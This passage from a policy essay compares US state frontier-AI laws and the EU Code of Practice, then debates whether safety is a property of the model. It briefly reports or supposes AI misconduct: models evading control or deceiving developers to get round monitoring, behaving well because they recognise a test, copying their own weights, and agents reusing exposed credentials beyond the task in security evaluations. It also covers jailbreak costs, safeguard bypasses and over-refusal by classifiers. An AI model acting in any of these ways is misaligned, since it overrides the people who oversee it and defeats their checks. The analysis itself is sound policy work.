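- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
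- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* sums up the bill's targets as attacks on infrastructure, weapons and automated crime, but omits the catch-all at the end of the bill's list. Nobody could have said in advance what the catch-all covered. If a model's false warnings had set off a panic that killed hundreds of people, a court might have called the deaths a grave harm to public safety, which would have brought misinformation under the bill. The bill didn't define "mass casualties" either.

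The same duties applied to everything on the list. Before training began, the developer had to have a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and protection against intruders. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care that people could tell which actions were the model's. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was unlawful. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The limit rose to 30 per cent for later violations.

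### Catastrophic risk in the three state laws

SB 53 replaced critical harm with "catastrophic risk". A database of AI laws reproduces the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The term covers foreseeable and material risks that arise when a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. The model must be likely to play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

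- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so destroyed data counts towards the billion dollars, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

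New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word. Hochul signed the amendments that aligned New York's act with it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

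The new definition adds one kind of harm to those covered by SB 1047 and drops several others. It lists a model's escape from control as a separate harm, which SB 1047 covered mainly through the crimes that a poorly supervised model might commit. It also omits SB 1047's catch-all, which makes the laws more predictable but removes the provision that might have covered a deadly panic.

The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, whereas SB 1047 covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state provision as covering "an unsupervised cyberattack". If a criminal spent a week directing a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, the risk of such an attack would not be catastrophic on a plain reading of the law in any of the three states,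 because a human supervised the model throughout. It probably would be if the criminal gave the model a target and left it to work alone. A court might avoid this odd result by deciding that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful", and the legislature's findings in SB 53 do mention AI-enabled hacking as a concern. But the definition is a poor fit for the attackers the NCSC described in November 2026, who were people using models as tools.

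The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up across many incidents. If criminals use a model to commit 30,000 separate frauds costing victims $50,000 each, the total is $1.5 billion, but each fraud is far below the threshold. SB 1047 had at least allowed for a "series of cyberattacks" on infrastructure. The NCSC's evidence suggests that AI adds little to any one attack but may add a great deal over a year, and none of the three state laws counts harm cumulatively.

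### One attack and the exclusions

SB 53 excludes certain risks from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the other two states copy the exclusions. Suppose a man releases poison gas in a railway station and kills 60 people, after spending weeks asking a frontier chatbot for help. The death toll passes the threshold and chemical weapons are on the list, so whether the definition covers the attack depends on what the chatbot contributed.

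Information doesn't count if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The exclusion applies if the chatbot only repeated a page from a chemistry textbook, but probably not if it drew on forty sources, put the steps in order and worked out why the man's first attempt had failed, since no public source offers that advice in a similar form. This comes close to measuring marginal risk, because only what the model added counts. A developer can't name a rival's chatbot as the public source, so the comparison is always with a world without foundation models.

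The California Legislature had worded the exclusion differently in SB 1047, where the test was whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. A report in an obscure archive might have failed that test. Under SB 53 the same report probably counts as public, even if few people could have found it. The change favours developers and weakens the exclusion's link to marginal risk, because much of the help a novice needs is in finding and understanding scattered material.

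Now suppose the man got his instructions from a specialised chemistry program that used the frontier model only to translate its menus into Spanish. SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Translating menus is not a material contribution, so the attack falls outside the definition. The exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. If the model had instead translated the instructions themselves from a language the man couldn't read, a court could rule either way, because SB 53 doesn't define "materially".

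The remaining exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the gas escaped from an army laboratory that was lawfully using the model to design protective masks, SB 53 would not apply, no matter how much the model's advice had contributed. The exclusion presumably reflects the limits of a state's authority over the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The exclusion would not cover an official who used the model for a private crime, because the activity has to be lawful.

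The exclusions determine what the developer should have planned for and what it must report. If the attack counts, a California developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about its safety measures or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Ordinary law still governs whether the developer has to compensate the victims' families. The duties in all three acts add to those in other laws, and under New York's act a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

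### Systemic risk in the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice divides the risks more finely. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with the most powerful models, requires every company that signs it to assess these "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from accidents as well as attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
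- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those that become easier for human attackers
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The cyber category clearly covers human attackers who use a model as a tool.

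Harmful manipulation is the only one of these listed risks, in either Europe or the American states, that concerns what people believe, and it is much narrower than ordinary misinformation. It would cover a campaign that used a chatbot to send millions of voters a tailored lie about the date of an election, but not a chatbot that gave a voter the wrong date by mistake, because the error isn't strategic.

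Signatories also have to consider risks beyond the specified ones. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, public mental health, non-discrimination, democratic processes and the environment, and risks from illegal, hateful or false content. The Code treats a model's tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or discriminate as a possible source of systemic risk. A company must consider bias and false answers, but the heavier duties apply only if it concludes that they pose a systemic risk.

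For each risk it identifies, the company has to write scenarios, run suitable tests and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

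The table compares the coverage. For the American laws, "yes" assumes that the harm would be large enough to pass the threshold.

| Harm | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes, and accidents too |
| Cyberattack that a person directs | Yes, on critical infrastructure, if the model gives precise instructions | Apparently not | Yes, if large-scale and sophisticated |
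| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if large-scale and sophisticated |
| Other serious crime by an unsupervised model | Yes | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Not by name |
| Model escaping control | Mainly through the harm it goes on to do | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of large populations | Only under the catch-all, if at all | No | Yes |
| Ordinary false content and bias | No | No | Only if the company finds a systemic risk |
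| Accident that kills one person | No | Report only, after loss of control or interference with the weights | Report within ten days |

### Misinformation, bias and small accidents

The state laws prohibit developers from misleading people about the catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The laws don't cover bias, and they cover falsehoods that a model produces only when the model uses them to steal more than a billion dollars without human supervision.

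Some small accidents must be reported. In all three states, a developer must report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person is hurt. None of the acts defines loss of control. If a hospital's software agent ignores an instruction to stop and a patient is injured, the developer may have to report it, but only if courts use the ordinary meaning of the term rather than the stricter one used by Bengio and colleagues. If a patient dies after a chatbot gives the wrong dose, the American laws clearly require no report, because nobody lost control of the model, but a company that has signed the European Code would have ten days to make one.

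Other laws deal with much of what the frontier laws leave out. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws California enacted in 2025, including SB 53. Another of these laws requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that other states have considered bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

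Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 205, addressed discrimination. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, calls it a landmark and contrasts it with SB 1047. Colorado has since replaced the act, so even a pioneering law on bias can be less settled than the frontier laws. *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians*, from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, describes a bill on deepfakes that would strengthen protection against AI impersonation and defamation and place new duties on the large platforms that create and host such material.

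Election deepfakes are harder to regulate. California passed laws against deceptive ones in 2024, but a federal judge struck one down the following year for violating free speech. A law that makes developers assess whether their models would help build a weapon raises far fewer free-speech questions. This is a practical reason to keep misinformation out of a frontier law, because a court's objection to the speech provisions could leave the whole statute tied up in litigation.

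### The complaint from Congress

Members of Congress criticized SB 1047 for covering too little. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. A letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of California's Assembly, objected that the bill concentrated on speculative misuse when scams and non-consensual pornography were already happening. The House Science Committee Democrats published both letters.

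Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, then urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to a news story that iSideWith reposted. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reports that they criticised the bill for focusing on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglecting deepfakes and disinformation. In a statement reproduced in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna agreed that legislation was needed and named misinformation, deepfakes and growing wealth inequality among the risks. But he feared that this bill would be ineffective.

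Supporters replied that a law about catastrophes need not deal with every other harm as well. The bill's wording supports them, since its duties added to those in other laws and left existing rules on discrimination and fraud in place. Some supporters also argued that lawmakers should not wait until a harm is demonstrable. *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to the House Democrats, points to social media, where misinformation and damage to mental health had spread before anyone acted, and calls for action on AI before the harm occurs. Wiener objected to leaving the matter to Washington because, he said, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks, apart from banning TikTok.

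The reply is correct about how statutes work, but it doesn't fully answer the letters. Lofgren and her colleagues can be read as objecting that California was spending limited legislative time on the wrong dangers. That would be a good objection if frontier bills crowded out other AI laws, but California's record suggests that they don't. Newsom signed over a dozen AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, and California enacted more than a dozen the next year, when it also passed SB 53.

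Lofgren's objection that the harms were "hypothetical" is weakest for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided break-ins at AISI make an unsupervised cyberattack look much less speculative than it did in 2024. The objection remains arguable for biology, where the laboratory trial with novices found no significant help from mid-2025 models, and for loss of control, which experts still disagree about.

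### Lumping across the whole field

If the California Legislature had added everything on Lofgren's list to SB 1047, it would have created the conflation that other critics complain about. Employers and lenders are often best placed to prevent discrimination, because they choose which decisions to use an AI system for and can compare its results for different groups. Platforms can take down deepfakes, data-centre operators control much of the energy and water that AI consumes, and job losses are a problem for governments. These harms differ in who should act, when, on what evidence and with what remedy. Requiring developers to test their models before release would have done little about most of them, but it might have given the public the impression that somebody was dealing with them.

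Lofgren instead seems to have wanted separate rules for separate harms, which is roughly what California has. After the veto, she said that any AI risk framework should be empirical and "fit for purpose" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024), and the letter to Rivas asked for a more targeted approach.

The American state laws therefore don't lump misinformation together with weapons, because they don't cover misinformation at all. Arguments for the laws do group such harms together. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047 for legislators, opens with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies. They describe risks that range from entrenched inequality, through manipulation and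 misinformation, to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. SB 1047 would have dealt with loss of control but done almost nothing about inequality. Someone who read only that page could reasonably have expected a much broader bill.

The European Code puts manipulation and weapons under one procedure, so it is more open to the charge of lumping harms together. It generally guards against this by requiring separate scenarios, tests and criteria for each risk. It also requires companies to define "risk tiers", levels of danger based on what a model can do. If tiers don't suit a risk such as discrimination, the company may use other criteria. It can't do so for the four specified risks, so it has to measure manipulation mainly by the model's capabilities, as it does for biological weapons.

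This measure works poorly for manipulation, because a propagandist's success depends more on finding readers than on how persuasive the model is. The Code reduces the problem by letting companies add other measures to their tiers and requiring them to monitor models after release.

The rule also makes more sense when a chatbot manipulates its own users in conversation, a case the Code specifically mentions. A developer that runs the service controls both the model and the channel, can measure the effect in advance and can change how the chatbot behaves. The charge of conflation is much weaker in this case, though it is sound for chatbot-written propaganda that circulates elsewhere.

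### Lumping within the catastrophic category

The narrower criticism is that the state laws impose the same duties for weapons misuse, autonomous crime and loss of control. California's lawmakers grouped these risks knowingly. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy, refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". The next table lists the resulting duties.

| Harm | State laws: before any harm | State laws: when a report is due | EU Code |
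|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | After harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Own scenarios, tests and tiers; no release until the risk is acceptable |
| Crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model | The same | The same | The same for cyber offence; other crime only if the company identifies it |
| Loss of control | The same, with particular attention to internal use | After one death or injury, or after some kinds of deception with no injury | Own scenarios, tests and tiers; no release until the risk is acceptable |
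| Harmful manipulation | None | None | The same as for loss of control |
| Bias and ordinary misinformation | None | None | Consider when identifying risks; report serious breaches of rights laws within 15 days |

Grouping the three catastrophic dangers is justified when deciding who should act, since the early work falls to the developer in each case. The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights, and that protection helps against both theft and a model that tries to copy itself.

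The state laws treat the harms less uniformly in timing, a difference that appears in developers' duties rather than in the definition of catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't ask a model for help with a weapon until they have access to it, so a report at release is timely for misuse. Loss of control could begin inside the company months earlier. The laws account for this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also normally send the state a summary of any assessments of this risk every three months.

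The harms differ most in how a company can test for them and reduce them. To find out whether a model helps with weapons, a company can compare novices who have it with novices who don't. It can reduce that risk by training the model to refuse and by closing suspicious accounts. Refusals and account closures would do little about a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. For that, the company needs ways to monitor what the model does and limit what it can access. The state laws require the company to describe how it sets danger thresholds and applies "mitigations", but they leave the content to the company and don't prescribe any of these tests or safeguards.

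One company could therefore publish separate thresholds, tests and safeguards for each danger, while another could write a careful chapter on biology and two vague paragraphs on loss of control. The laws' wording does little to prevent the second approach. New York's act requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles these matters, which is slightly firmer than the requirement in California and Illinois to describe how it "approaches" them. The European Code requires a threshold for each danger, but no state does. The weakness of the state laws is vagueness, which critics could mistake for lumping the dangers together, because a vague duty looks the same whatever the danger.

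The category of autonomous crime covers both misuse and accidents. The laws treat a model that empties bank accounts the same way whether a thief deployed it to steal or it was pursuing a harmless goal badly. This mostly makes sense for prevention, since monitoring an agent's actions and limiting its access to money would help in both cases. Banning the thief's account would help only in the first, but the laws don't prevent a company from doing that too.

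The state laws separate the dangers most sharply in their rules on incident reporting, and the distinction they make is strange. A developer must report that a model has deceived it to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. But if the developer discovers that a customer has spent months trying to get help with a pathogen, and closes the account before anyone is hurt, none of the three acts requires a report, because misuse of this kind becomes a critical safety incident only when harm results.

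SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any unauthorised use that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which could well have covered the customer with the pathogen. A biological attack can't be undone, so the state has at least as much reason to want an early warning about that customer as about the deceptive model. On this point, the laws wrongly distinguish between two risks that call for the same treatment.

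## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

Critics who want the law to target uses instead of models often draw on an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety depends mostly on the setting in which someone uses a model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about much everyday misuse, but it doesn't follow that developers should have no duties, and neither of them claims that it does.

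### The argument step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, object to an assumption they find throughout the AI industry, that a developer can make a model safe by testing and training it before release. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on context, such as who wants it and what they will do with it.
2. The model lacks that context, because a person who means harm can leave it out of the request.
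3. A model therefore cannot reliably refuse harmful uses while allowing harmless ones. Strict settings turn away innocent people, and lenient settings help guilty ones.
4. The main defences against misuse therefore have to lie outside the model, at the points where attackers use what it produces.

Phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or money, is their clearest example. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive emails tailored to particular people. But such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can check attachments and links, and companies have been improving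 these defenses for two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to make biological weapons can already find information about pathogens on the internet. The hard parts of an attack are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. AI might help with these too, but most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary ones about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving no help.

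Their third example is disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

The biological example is the weakest of these. A fraudster's request for an email can be identical to an honest one, but if only "most" of a bioterrorist's questions are ordinary, a model could refuse the others. Narayanan and Kapoor also require certainty, which no safety measure provides. The laboratory trial with novices fits their view that the practical work is the main obstacle, at least for models from mid-2025.

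### The limits they set

The essay is mainly about misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor define broadly enough to include cheating on homework, since a model can't distinguish an essay question set as homework from one asked for another reason. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They exclude people's reliance on bad legal or medical advice, where they accept that studying models makes sense. Their argument therefore has little bearing on a developer's duty to measure how often a chatbot recommends a wrong dose.

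They also admit exceptions within misuse. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They make another exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. They added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudity, while a refusal to write any emails would be hard to justify.

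This correction, which appears in a footnote, changes the argument a good deal. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for the same kind of help and one of them intends harm. If they want a polite email about a deadline, refusing them all would inconvenience 9,999 people to stop one fraudster, who can write the email anyway. If they want detailed advice on handling a dangerous virus, refusing would delay 9,999 students and scientists, but it might deny a terrorist help that is hard to find elsewhere. The model has equally little information about its users in both cases, but the harm from each kind of mistake differs. For the worst harms, a developer can reasonably accept many wrong refusals to prevent one wrong answer.

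### Motors, blenders and computer chips

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng used the argument against SB 1047 while the legislature was considering the bill. He distinguishes a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor, and adds that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He would therefore regulate applications instead of the technology.

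In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar comparison with computer chips. He imagines a legislator in 1984 who fears that terrorists will detonate bombs by remote control and voyeurs will hide cameras in locker rooms, and who therefore makes Intel and Motorola test every new chip for dangerous uses. The tests would reveal little, because the same image sensor can go into an ordinary smartphone or a spy camera. Lee would rather ask about the finished system, including whether it can act in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a person oversees its decisions.

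Both comparisons work well when a model is one part of a product that someone else designs. A model's developer can't test a hospital's triage tool before the hospital has designed it. Ng is also right that useful applications vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a rule that made general-purpose models scarce would prevent a great many useful applications.

The motor comparison is less fair to SB 1047, because even the earlier draft that Ng was criticising did not make developers responsible for every harmful use. His blender example also doesn't fully support his argument, because examining the motor can show that a blender is dangerous, even though it can't show that the blender is safe. For instance, the motor's insulation might be likely to catch fire.

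A motor does the same job in a blender as in a bomb, but motors are too easy to get for their supply to limit bomb-making. A model might provide expertise, which is often scarce. A motor's manufacturer also loses control of it after the sale, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still watch for abuse and close accounts. Open-weight models are more like motors in this respect, except that anyone can copy them for almost nothing.

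Lee observes that nobody ships a bare model to consumers. This is true of chatbots, but it means the leading developers sell systems as well as models, so regulating systems would still involve regulating the same companies. Developers do release open-weight models on their own, though to programmers rather than consumers. A reader commenting on the article objected that rules for finished systems might come too late, because people can copy and modify open models and steal closed ones. The reader added that if models could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they would need rules more like those for fissile material.

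Chips have become regulated since 1984. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls these controls a modest intervention. The controls limit who can obtain the chips and don't require testing each one for dangerous uses, so they don't refute Lee. But they suggest that governments can regulate a general-purpose component without knowing where it will end up.

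The comparisons fail most clearly when a model works as an agent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it into a form that a computer can check. In a task that long, the model chooses the intermediate steps, reads the results and changes course, whereas a motor makes no choices about the work it powers.

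Some of those choices can cause harm that nobody requested. In the security evaluations of summer 2026, models reached real systems by reusing exposed credentials. An inspector who looked only at the purpose of the exercise would have found nothing wrong. A model's tendency to take such shortcuts carries over into every product built on it. The developer can measure that tendency and train against it, so this part of safety comes close to being a property of the model. A deployer can still reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can reach.

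### Cullen O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on several points but rejected their general rule. He replied that some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the system around it or the setting where it is deployed. He said that deciding where each measure belongs takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one level don't help.

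This claim is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of it through the exceptions they make. The remaining disagreement is over how many cases are exceptions, which depends on how well each step of their argument holds outside their examples.

Harm depends on context for emails, computer code and most other things people ask for. This includes much security work, where the same tools can help both defenders and attackers, a dilemma Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. But context matters much more for some requests than for others. Child sexual abuse material, at one extreme, has no innocent use. Detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous has a few legitimate users, and a developer can identify many of them individually.

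The claim that a model lacks context was strongest when people mostly asked models for single pieces of text. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign can see the list of victims, their personal details and the stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the attacker's own software can divide the work into tasks that look harmless separately, so that only that software contains the harmful plan. This is a good answer, but the attacker then has to do the planning that made the agent worth using. Even an agent that sees the whole task of breaking into a network may have no way of knowing whether the network's owner hired the person giving the instructions.

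The developer often has context that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an account that has made hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request, and that a campaign already on social media can be evidence of what its author intended. They think real-time checks by AI cannot match patient human analysts.

*AI as Normal Technology* warns that letting a model read a user's private files for context on the user's intentions would give attackers a new way to steal those files. Such access would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to a developer that checks once whether a customer is a real laboratory, because the model doesn't need to see any of the documents.

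### One model, two products

Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are a test of whether safety belongs to the model or to its use, because Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), Mythos lacks those safeguards and only authorised organisations can use it. They apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

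Anthropic evidently thinks the two products are not equally safe to offer to the public, as they would be if safety were simply a property of the trained weights. That judgement supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The verification programmes also establish who is asking, which provides some of the context missing from a request.

But Anthropic had to find out what the model could do before deciding that the public version needed safeguards. The ability to find and exploit software flaws belongs to the underlying model, so both products have it. Danger can therefore be largely a property of the model even when safety isn't. A thief who stole the weights would get that ability without Anthropic's access rules or monitoring. This is why *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post about developers' safety claims, strongly emphasizes protecting models from criminals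 who might steal and publish them.

The arrangement dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This gives the developer an option between helping everyone and refusing everyone, since a user whose harmless request triggers the safeguard may still get an answer, though a worse one.

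Even so, the safeguards hindered legitimate users. They include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but it still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

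Anthropic didn't have to refuse all bioengineering requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said a developer would have to do to be sure. It found a middle position that places much of the burden on virologists using the public product. The 85 per cent figure isn't enough to judge whether the new position is better, because it doesn't measure whether more dangerous requests now get through.

Bypassed safeguards can also prompt government action. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. A developer may have more information about users than its model has, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended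 both models for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, which suggests that the marginal risk was small. The new classifier brought more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

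The repair was a classifier that runs alongside the main model. But a classifier works from much the same text as the model, and that text doesn't show what a person will do with an innocent-looking email. Moving a safeguard outside the weights therefore doesn't by itself provide the missing context. Account reviews and identity checks provide more of it, and the developer is in a good position to carry them out.

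### How much developers' safeguards differ

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, offers better evidence on whether safeguards can work. It ranks models from four developers by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model. It counted a model as broken in a field, such as biology or cyberattacks, when a single reusable method defeated its safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests.

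FAR.AI found ways to bypass the safeguards of two of the four models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, for less than $300 each. For Grok 4.5, this cost $58 across every field tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

These prices measure how hard it was to find a weakness with FAR.AI's own tools. They apply to an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert work produced ten times as many successful methods. FAR.AI also tested only a sample of known attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the exact ranking may not last. But all four models faced the same test, and the gap of more than a hundredfold is too wide for these caveats to explain.

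The gap suggests that a developer's efforts matter, even if, as *AI as Normal Technology* argues, training models to refuse misuse is inherently brittle and unlikely to be fixable. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already have defences against.

The result doesn't contradict the phishing example, though, because a model could score perfectly on the leaderboard and still write the fraudster's email. FAR.AI measured resistance to requests for plainly harmful help, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most concerned with misuse that doesn't require getting past any safeguard.

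FAR.AI measured the safety of the whole service a developer runs, not of the weights alone. Its definition of safeguards includes training a model to refuse, which changes the weights, but also filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A high score doesn't show which of these safeguards was effective, and the same model with fewer filters might do much worse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

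One company's strong safeguards also provide limited protection for everyone else. FAR.AI expects an attacker who fails with one model to try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest models available. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* argues that guardrails are modestly effective on hosted models but that sophisticated users can turn to open ones, so policy has to deal with the downstream effects of misuse.

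*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay that finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, explains the problem by distinguishing hazards, which make future harm possible, from the harms themselves. Reducing one hazard may not reduce the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the emphasis on broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Fable 5's safeguards might likewise keep an attacker from using the model but not prevent the attack. That is a reason to strengthen hospital networks and DNA screening while keeping the safeguards, just as New Orleans still needs its levees.

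### From a claim about safety to a claim about law

If safety is not only a property of the model, nobody can rule out harm by examining a model in isolation. But knowing what causes harm doesn't settle who should have legal duties, so the conclusion that models should not be regulated needs further support. Road safety depends on drivers, weather and road design, yet governments still set standards for brakes. Critics of regulating models have to show that duties on developers would achieve too little or cost too much. Ng makes that case against broad liability, but his comparison with motors is no reason to exempt developers from reporting dangerous incidents.

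Narayanan and Kapoor accept some duties on developers. In 2024 they suggested that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They wanted outsiders to lead red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. The red teaming would be meant to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do. AISI's tests of whether models can take over a company network serve much the same purpose.

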